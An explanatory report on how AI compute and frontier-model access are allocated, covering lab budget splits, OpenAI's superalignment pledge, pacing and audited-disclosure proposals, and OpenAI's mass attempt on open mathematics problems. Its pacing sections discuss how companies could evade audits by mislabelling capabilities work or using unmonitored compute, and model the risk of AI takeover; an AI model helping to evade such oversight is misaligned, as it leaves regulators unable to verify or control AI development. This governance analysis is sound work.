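# Who decides which problems a powerful AI system works on

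## What is being allocated and where the decisions are made

Allocation means deciding who gets a scarce resource, how much they get and for what purpose. Hospitals allocate donor organs, and observatories allocate nights on a telescope. The most capable AI models and the computing power that runs them are also too scarce to serve everyone who wants them, so someone has to choose which problems they work on. The same computers could be used next month to look for a tuberculosis drug, answer a retailer's customers, sort a government's intelligence files or help design the next AI models.

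Several mechanisms determine which problems a system works on. Under laboratory discretion, the company that owns the model decides by rules it writes itself ("laboratory" in this field usually means such a company, for instance OpenAI). A government can buy the use of a model by contract or issue orders, including priority-rated orders, which a supplier must by law fill before others. Public research bodies allocate time on state-owned computers by merit review, in which experts in the field rank the applications. Under market pricing, the resource goes to whoever will pay most. In practice the mechanisms overlap. A laboratory may sell at a market price, but only to customers its own rules admit and within limits a government sets.

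### Chips and models

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It can be measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit, a type of chip used for AI, running for one hour. Training produces the model, and inference runs it to answer requests. Both use GPU-hours, and a GPU-hour used for one is unavailable for the other.

The other scarce thing is access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time, whether or not its owner has released it. Chips are scarce because only so many exist, but a trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Access to it is scarce because the owner keeps the file on its own machines and chooses who can use the model, whether to earn money, to keep rivals from learning how it works or to prevent misuse. If the owner published the file, access would no longer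 be scarce, though everyone would still need chips to run the model.

So a user can have computing time without a frontier model, or a capable model without much computing time. Each year the US Department of Energy gives research groups time on its largest supercomputers through a programme called INCITE. Its awards for 2026 include a million node-hours for a University of Michigan researcher to build AI models for materials science (a node is one of the many linked computers that make up the machine), and 1.3 million for a researcher at the firm Qubit Pharmaceuticals to build models for drugs that target RNA (INCITE, 2025). The programme provides machine time, data storage and technical support, but a group that also wants a frontier model has to get it from the company that owns it. A subscriber to a commercial chatbot, by contrast, may have a very capable model but reach a usage limit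 long before the model has checked a million candidate molecules.

### How short the supply is

INCITE also offers a good measure of the shortage, because it records both what researchers request and what they receive. For 2026, they requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. That was about 2.2 times what the programme had available (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). Each Frontier node holds four GPUs, so researchers requested roughly 328 million GPU-hours and received 148 million.

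Reviewers found 88% of all proposals meritorious, but only 46% of new proposals won computing time, so most of the rejected applicants had respectable projects. The ratio probably overstates the shortage, though, because INCITE charges only users who want to keep their results proprietary, and people ask for more of something when it is free.

Paying customers have also faced a shortage. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told investors in August 2026 that its customers' forecasts implied its sales would double the next year, but that it expected growth of about 70% because its suppliers could not keep up. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Customers' forecasts may overstate demand, since buyers who fear a shortage have reason to order too much, and by late 2026 there were signs that some had.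 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Nvidia nonetheless raised its sales forecast for the following year in mid-November, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*.

Supply also responds slowly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about two years to go from project approval to running chips in the United States, and three and a half in Germany. Gluts and shortages can therefore follow each other without the underlying problem going away. A glut of chips would not widen access to models either, because a laboratory that reserves its strongest model for its own staff would go on doing so however cheap GPU-hours became.

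### Compute as a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the argument that governments can steer AI by allocating compute. The argument starts from the physical character of chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Whoever holds the chips can withhold them from a particular person, a property the paper calls excludability. Regulators can count chips and measure what they do, and very few firms can carry out some of the steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models are far easier to copy, so governments can influence AI most effectively through hardware.

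Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use that control over compute: visibility (knowing who is building what), enforcement (making sure rules are followed) and allocation. Allocation includes favouring beneficial kinds of AI over others, spreading AI development and use across and within countries, changing the overall pace of progress, and joining with other governments in one very large project. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the same writers, including Heim and Anderljung, gives more concrete examples, such as subsidised compute for work on public health or clean energy, and for academics, startups and poorer countries. It also raises the idea of a public reserve of chips, which a government could release or hold back to speed AI up or slow it down.

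The case against comes largely from the same sources. A large stock of compute is economically and politically valuable, so putting one body in charge of it invites companies to capture that body and officials to abuse their power. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so controlling compute becomes less effective over time. Some specialised models with dangerous abilities already need little compute. Sastry and colleagues disagreed about which of their mechanisms would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues say readers are right to be suspicious for that reason.

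Control over chips also gives only coarse influence over which problems an AI system works on. Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" to mean influence over which AI systems get built, when, and by whom, which leaves open what a system works on once it exists. According to Heim and colleagues, the operator of a data centre sees how many chips a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. The operator may be able to use this information to tell training from inference, but could hardly tell a tuberculosis project from an advertising campaign. A company that runs its own model for customers is much better placed to do so, because the text of every request arrives on its servers. Whoever controls the chips can therefore choose among users, but the choice among problems falls mostly to whoever controls the model.

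### Four points of decision

A person or a rule determines what happens at four points between a laboratory's stock of chips and an answer to somebody's problem.

The laboratory first divides its compute between its own work and inference for customers. Its own work includes training new models, safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make AI models more capable. The split varies, but the laboratory has a clear incentive to keep more for itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a loop in which more compute yields stronger models, which bring in customers, revenue and better internal tools for making the next model. An hour of compute sold to a customer earns money once, whereas an hour used for research may improve every later model. Compute ownership is so concentrated (Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share alone at about a quarter of the world's total)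 that one company's internal budget decisions can affect what AI works on more than most public research programmes do.

Staff then decide how to use the computing time the laboratory kept. They can put their strongest model, even one that no customer has seen, to work on a mathematical conjecture, a disease or the code for its successor. Outsiders don't apply for this time, so a malaria researcher whose problem the staff never considered receives no refusal to complain about. That makes this choice the hardest of the four to criticise from outside.

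Outsiders become involved at the next point, where the laboratory decides which users it will serve and which requests the model will answer. These tests are separate, since a reputable hospital can send a request that the laboratory's filters block, and a harmless request can come from a country the laboratory does not serve. Some laboratories combine the two tests in a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that others cannot use. Governments can intervene here too, by forbidding the laboratory to serve certain users or insisting that it serve others.

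The remaining decision is how much each user gets. Prices, usage caps and queues mostly determine this, with little formality. Yet a group that gets ten GPU-hours for a problem that needs ten thousand has in practice been refused.

The early choices limit the later ones. If a laboratory keeps nearly all its chips for itself, a generous admissions policy gives outsiders little. A laboratory can also devote most of its compute to customers but give them only its second-best model. Other institutions make fewer of these choices. A national supercomputing centre without its own frontier model mainly chooses among outside applicants and sets the size of their awards.

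### Three questions for any mechanism

Allocation mechanisms differ in how openly they settle contested priorities. People disagree about whether a treatment for obesity matters more than one for tuberculosis, and no measurement will end the disagreement, because they differ over what counts: the number of patients, the severity of the illness, or whether anyone else would do the work. Some mechanisms use an explicit ranking that critics can dispute. Others, such as prices or a first come, first served rule, set priorities without anyone stating them.

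One decision is how to treat dual-use requests, whose answers could serve protection or research as well as serious harm. A list of the weak points in a hospital's software helps both the engineer who will repair them and the criminal who will exploit them, and the two might word their requests identically. The decision-maker can judge the person, judge the request, refuse everyone or accept some risk, and each option has a drawback. Refusing everyone leaves the flaws unrepaired. Vetting people favours established institutions, which have the paperwork, over competent newcomers who lack it.

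The question of who has the right to decide what an AI system works on breaks down into simpler questions about who makes the decision, whether they publish their reasons, and whether a refused applicant can appeal. All three bear on the decision's legitimacy, meaning whether the people who lose by it have reason to accept it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where legitimacy comes from, but people who lose tend to ask much the same questions in any system.

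A sceptic could reply that the last question is out of place for a private company, since a bakery does not publish its reasons for choosing customers and a company owns the chips it paid for. This reply has some force where customers can go elsewhere, but less when a handful of companies own the best models and a large share of the chips, because an applicant refused by all of them is shut out. That does not mean governments should decide instead. Heim and colleagues list governments and regulators alongside companies among those who might abuse centralised control of compute, and the question of right applies to all of them.

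### An invented case

The mechanisms are easier to compare when applied to the same applicants. Suppose someone controls a pool of 100,000 GPU-hours, and each hour includes use of a frontier model, so an award grants both scarce resources, compute and model access. Five applicants want 180,000 hours in total. The applicants, bids and scores are made up.

| Applicant | Purpose | GPU-hours wanted | Bid per hour | Merit score (out of 10) | Complication |
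|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drug company | Obesity drug | 40,000 | $8 | 6 | |
| B. Kenyan university group | Tuberculosis | 40,000 | $1 | 9 | |
| C. Security firm | Finding flaws in hospital software | 30,000 | $5 | 7 | Dual-use |
| D. Virology laboratory | Forecasting influenza strains | 20,000 | $2 | 8 | Dual-use |
| E. Defence ministry | Intelligence analysis | 50,000 | $3 | 5 | Contested |

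The pool is small by industry standards. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 AI chips by December 2025, so it used about 100,000 GPU-hours every hour.

The applicants rank differently by bid than by score. The Kenyan group has the strongest proposal and the lowest bid, which reflects its budget and is a poor measure of what a tuberculosis treatment would be worth to patients. The virology laboratory's forecasts could help vaccine makers prepare for the right strains, but they might also help someone with bad intentions choose which viral changes to aim for. People disagree more fundamentally about the defence ministry's request than about the choice between obesity and tuberculosis. Some regard intelligence work as a basic duty of the state, and others object to a frontier model doing it at all.

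Partial awards are allowed, as in real programmes. Berrill and colleagues advise INCITE applicants to tie their planned runs to milestones, so that the awards committee can preserve as many milestones as possible when it cannot grant the full request. The value of a partial award depends on the work. Half the hours might let the drug company screen half its compounds, but an influenza forecast that runs out of compute before it finishes may be useless.

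Cutting every request in the same proportion would avoid the argument, but it would treat all five purposes as equally important, which hardly anyone believes, and it would reward exaggeration. Each applicant would get five ninths of what it asked for: 22,222 hours each for the drug company and the Kenyan group, 16,667 for the security firm, 11,111 for the virologists and 27,778 for the ministry. If the ministry had doubled its request to 100,000 hours and the others had stayed honest, its award would have risen to 43,478 hours, the Kenyan group's would have fallen to 17,391, and everyone would have learned to exaggerate in the next round.

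## How laboratories divide their compute among research, safety and customers

In the invented case, someone already controls a pool of 100,000 GPU-hours. A real laboratory sets the size of that pool when it divides its chips between its own work and its customers, before any outsider applies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats this division as an economist's budgeting problem, with capabilities research, safety research and customers competing for the same chips.

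### What each use takes

Laboratories start deciding how to divide their compute years ahead, when they sign contracts for chips. Companies have to disclose some of this when they first sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the most detailed disclosure so far from a company whose main business is frontier models. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the compute, according to Gan, who quotes the filing's passages on the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and put those commitments at roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

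*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sorts the work that a laboratory's chips do into capabilities research, safety research, safeguards and serving customers. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and running the AI agents that help with any of this. Safety research also trains models and runs experiments, for example to learn when a model deceives its users. Safeguards are classifiers, models that check customers' traffic for misuse, so they need more compute as the number of customers grows. Customers include free users as well as paying ones. Some chips always sit idle because they are spares, broken or newly installed.

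Research, safety and customer service overlap as categories of compute. If a laboratory trains its next model on customers' conversations, part of the compute that served those customers has also gone into capabilities research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Management decides how much compute each use gets. In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning its chips are interchangeable, and divides it among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with poorly suited infrastructure, so old contracts limit how managers can divide compute today.

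Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that a company which rations customers while keeping chips for research must value an extra hour of compute for research above the revenue that hour would earn from customers. That is plausible, though a company might also ration because it sold flat-price subscriptions and underestimated how much people would use them. Either way, the motive for favouring research is clear enough. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps build its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI.

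### Measured shares

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Only partial information is available about how OpenAI and its rivals divide their compute. The first four rows below come from Gan, who collects estimates by Epoch AI and others and derives limits from Anthropic's accounts. The last row comes from a snapshot that Anthropic published in September 2026, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

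| Laboratory and period | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% of compute spending on research and development | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% on research and development | Outside estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% on research and development; at least 62% on everything except paying customers | Outside estimate; limit from accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% on everything except paying customers | Limit from accounts |
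| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | Safety about 6% of research compute | Company's own estimate |

These figures measure different things. The first four rows are in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing on some chips than on others. Anthropic's 62% and 73% include free users and the company's internal use of its models, so its research share could be well below both.

Paying customers can get more compute even as their share of it falls. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. If the limits are close to the true shares, the part spent on paying customers rose from roughly $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a quarter.

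The safety figure is the weakest because it covers one week and relies on what Anthropic calls best-effort labels. It is also a share of research compute alone, so if research took 73% of all compute, safety would take a little over 4%. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026, in Chinese) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure the total effort. Much safety work does consist of people reading, designing tests and arguing. But a company could use the same caveat to excuse any number, and a single week shows no trend to check it against.

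Outsiders know little about how laboratories divide their compute because laboratories keep few records of it and have reason to hide those they keep, since a rival could use them to detect a coming training run. Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as a total, not by workload. An outside observer of a data centre might tell training from inference, as Heim and colleagues explained, but not safety research from capabilities research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

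### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise about dividing compute came in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

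The wording of OpenAI's pledge would have made it hard to enforce even with goodwill. OpenAI had not published how much compute it had secured, so nobody outside could work out 20% of it. The pledge was also for a share of a fixed amount of compute, while the company's total was growing. If that total doubled every year, chips that made up 20% of it in 2023 would make up 2.5% three years later, so OpenAI could have kept its word while safety's share shrank. The pledge also had no schedule, so for four years the company could answer any complaint by saying that the compute would come later.

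### The commitments of 2026

By 2026 the debate over how much compute safety research should get had widened to include how fast capabilities research should go. People in this debate use "pacing the frontier" to mean delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

Anthropic took the most concrete step. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's registration statement that it would take no pacing measures on its own except admitting outside evaluators, so the announcement went further than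 the filing had suggested.

The AI Futures Project modelled a delay to a training run and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so a laboratory can use the chips set aside for the run on other experiments and need not give them to customers or safety work.

The 14-day wait deals with the newer problem that a stronger model speeds up work on the next one as soon as staff can use it. By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested in August that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, a wait about 20 times as long as Anthropic's.

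OpenAI proposed limiting results instead of inputs. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while moving its compute into the second stage.

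None of these commitments sets a fixed share of compute for safety or for customers, and the White House Accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September doesn't either.

### Audited disclosure and a cap

Larsen and Dean's proposal, published in November 2026, would measure how companies divide their compute. The first part, on disclosure, would have a company log every workload in one database, with its GPU-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the company would also record the owner, the code and data, and links to any further jobs or AI agents it started, so that an auditor could follow the work from one job to the next. For inference, the company would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the output was later used in training. It would also record the text itself unless it had promised the customer not to keep it.

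The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, use AI and human judgement to sort the workloads into capabilities and everything else, and estimate how many chips stood idle. It would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would check it. Larsen and Dean also propose that the company describe a random sample of the projects classed as non-capabilities, perhaps 30, with larger projects more likely to be drawn.

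The sample would catch a large amount of disguised capabilities research sooner than a small amount. If a tenth of the hours in the exempt category were really capabilities research, and the auditor would recognise it from a description, thirty draws would miss it about 4% of the time. If only a fiftieth were, they would miss it about 55% of the time, but the chance of missing it in six consecutive reports would be under 3%.

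The second part is a cap on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean published two example charts, one with pacing and one without, showing what a disclosure might look like for a hypothetical company.

| Use of compute (illustrative) | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
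| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts as capabilities, so the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the difference goes to customers. At a laboratory with 100,000 chips, customers would gain 32,000 GPU-hours every hour, enough to fill the whole pool in the hypothetical case in a little over three hours.

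Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

The cap depends on a definition of capabilities research that companies cannot easily get around. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if the work also improves safety, but they admit that a precise definition is hard to write. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set two requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, even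 when companies relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

Westover and Sheffield reject counting everything a company does as capabilities, although that would meet all these conditions. They want companies to be able to use their remaining compute on safety, and to keep serving outsiders because this spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would instead exempt some kinds of work and ignore activities that use little compute, but err towards counting too much. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these prove too hard to judge.

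Erring that way would force a safety project that might also make models more useful to compete with training runs for space under the cap, and a company short of space would be tempted to cut it first. In August, Lifland and colleagues had avoided the classification problem with minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions, and auditors would not judge whether the work was really about safety. A laboratory that disguised capabilities research as safety work would therefore be giving it to its competitors. The exceptions are the weak point, because some safety findings, such as ways to make a model misbehave, are dangerous to publish.

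Larsen and Dean think their basic auditing method is too weak to verify a slowdown. They worry most that companies could misclassify capabilities work or move it to computers outside the log. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues for building the system anyway, because companies can evade nearly any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. This includes rules that never mention compute, such as a wait before staff use a new model. If that is right, outsiders cannot confirm Anthropic's 14-day wait without something like these disclosures.

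### Whether customers or research should pay for safety

Under the cap, the extra compute for safety comes out of capabilities research. It could instead come out of the compute that serves customers, and Gan uses a model to compare the two options by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose.

The model covers the time between an AI that can automate coding and one that outperforms top experts at everything, which is 18 months if nothing changes. In the starting split, capabilities research takes 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute that research gets, so halving research's share slows progress to about 71% of its former pace. Because compute keeps growing, that delays the finish by only 4.1 months. By the same equation, cutting research's share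 from 64% to 15% causes a delay of about nine months, close to Larsen and Dean's figure of a year.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Its probability per month, the hazard, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability. The term h(F) is the danger of living with a model of that level for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step up. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down all later danger. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

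A regulator may take compute from customers only until they lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get over the 18 months. That value is also proportional to the square root of their share of compute, so cutting the share from 45% to i reduces the value by a fraction 1 − √(i/0.45). Setting this fraction to 0.115 gives i = 35.2%. Giving safety the 9.8 percentage points taken from customers raises its share from 5% to 14.8%, and if that split never changes, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

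Shifting safety work earlier lowers the probability further. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger still to come, and customers lose less early on, when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% by halfway to the final capability level. It lowers the probability from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases H falls by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The halving is a result of the model, but the starting probabilities are Gan's own judgements.

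Taking compute for safety from capabilities research delays better models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the baseline, a percentage point of compute taken from research removes about 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for capabilities research to end and free its chips. If they could use all those chips immediately, it is better to take the safety compute from them directly, because the delay would hurt them more. If the chips can't be used to serve customers, the delay does them little harm, and research should give up compute too. The break-even point comes when customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute.

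Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on how a laboratory already divides its compute. When research takes more than about 64%, a cut causes so little delay that the extra compute should come from research, whatever happens to the chips later. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% for early 2026 is above that threshold, and Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities work. Gan concedes that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64%. OpenAI's estimated 50% for 2025 is well below the threshold.

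The answer depends on some assumptions more than others. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40%. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the compute for safety should come from customers even if they could never use the freed chips. Gan also assumes that customers' value grows with the square root of their compute. If the value of extra inference falls faster than that, the compute should come from research in every case, and if it falls more slowly, from customers.

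The model assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months end. If the danger continues, the constant rule that Gan picks for uncertain conditions leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99%, at least when customers can use all the freed chips. The model includes only one laboratory and represents its rivals with a 12-month limit on delay. It also assumes that the regulator can see which compute goes to safety and which to capabilities, which Larsen and Dean's auditors would have to find out.

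### Who decides, and who can object

At Anthropic, the executives decide how to divide compute, and few people can remove them. According to the registration statement, a company formed by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust of people with no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The trust is a real check on paper, but by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them.

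Anthropic's general explanation for its split is that its strategy prioritizes frontier research. It has also said it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on pacing. Neither statement explains why safety got 6% of research compute that week rather than 3% or 12%. OpenAI published a reason for its 20%, the danger of AI that people cannot control, but gave no comparable public explanation of why its safety team ran short of compute.

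Nobody outside a laboratory can appeal its division of compute. A customer who reaches a usage limit can try another company, a shareholder can sell, and a researcher who disagrees with the split can resign and say so, as Leike did. Larsen and Dean propose putting disclosures of the split in the safety frameworks that a California law, SB 53, requires of large AI developers, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry legal liability. Regulators and investors could then act against a company that lied about its figures. A company that truthfully reported giving safety 1% of its compute would break no rule unless the law also set a cap or a minimum share.

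## How laboratories choose problems for their strongest models

The clearest example of how a laboratory's staff choose problems for the compute they keep comes from mathematics. In 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on about 4,000 of the field's open problems and published the results. Thousands of mathematicians complained that AI companies were working on their problems at all, whereas people who want a scarce resource usually complain about being denied it.

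### From ten problems to four thousand

OpenAI tries its models on unsolved research problems during development, as the company explained in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In May, this testing led to a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

At first, outsiders chose some of the problems. In February OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts in their fields, and published its attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). By August OpenAI's staff were choosing problems themselves, and picked ten on which, they said, nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, noted that OpenAI reported a cost below $2,000 per problem but did not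 mention how many others it had tried and failed to solve.

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new model. Just over three weeks later, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it announced that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. OpenAI said the pace had surprised its mathematicians.

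The main release, on 6 October, held 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not explain how staff drew up the list of problems.

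| Round (2026) | Problems | Who chose them | What OpenAI disclosed about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 10 | Outside experts | Published attempts at all ten |
| August | 10 | OpenAI, from problems stuck for a decade or more | Nothing on how many others it tried |
| October | About 4,000 | OpenAI | The number attempted |

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's October release within days. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved, and another 27% are solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which is normal for new mathematics. The 372 are about 9% of the problems attempted, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. Neither rate means much unless readers know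 how staff chose the problems, since an easier list would produce a higher rate.

The exercise was cheap. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. In mid-2026, Anthropic was spending $4 million on compute and infrastructure about every hour and a half. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes alone, so one famous problem may have received as much compute as thousands of lesser ones combined.

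At least one other famous problem got special treatment. A 199-page paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and earlier proofs had excluded them from only a thin sliver of the region where they might lie. OpenAI noted that the result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of compute.

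### The medallists' objection

Before most of these results were public, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the whole practice. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. By 22 September nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration.

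The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that somebody understood something new. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks on the ideas, discussing them and simplifying them until they were fit for a textbook. A company that uses the same problem as a benchmark wants to show what its model can do, and a correct proof is enough for that. Once a model can produce proofs that nobody understands, a solved problem is no longer a sign of understanding, and the medallists fear that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

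They also call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources. Supervisors often suggest a problem to build a student's skills, regardless of how important the answer is. Companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to the earlier work the model drew on, which raises questions of plagiarism.

The declaration covers two kinds of harm. A company can fix undigested proofs and missing citations by improving how it publishes, but it can't give a student back a problem that its model has solved, so it can prevent that loss only by leaving the problem alone. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had described the worst case in August in a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at OpenAI's offices. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Litt fears a world in which human expertise in the subject is "totally lost".

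Before the medallists issued their statement, sixteen mathematicians had published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which had more than 130 signatories on the day it appeared, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. It grew out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden, in the Netherlands. The London Mathematical Society, in a notice under the same title as the declaration, highlighted its concerns about the reliability of automatically generated results and about who gets credit for them. The declaration says mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI, and it makes recommendations to individuals, institutions, governments and industry. The sixteen mathematicians consulted widely, and Tao regretted that the medallists, who drafted their declaration within a week, had no time to do the same.

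Letting mathematicians choose whether to use AI protects them from having to work with it, but it gives them no control over a company that uses its own model on their problems.

### The replies

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he explained that mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. Gowers leans towards the problem-solvers and did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. He has had early, free access to OpenAI's models but has never taken payment from the company. He also runs a research group whose approach to automated proof has been largely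 overtaken by those models.

If Gowers is right about the range of mathematicians' aims, OpenAI's aims overlap with the field's more than the medallists acknowledge, because some mathematicians simply want to know whether a conjecture is true. Those mathematicians might still choose different conjectures from OpenAI.

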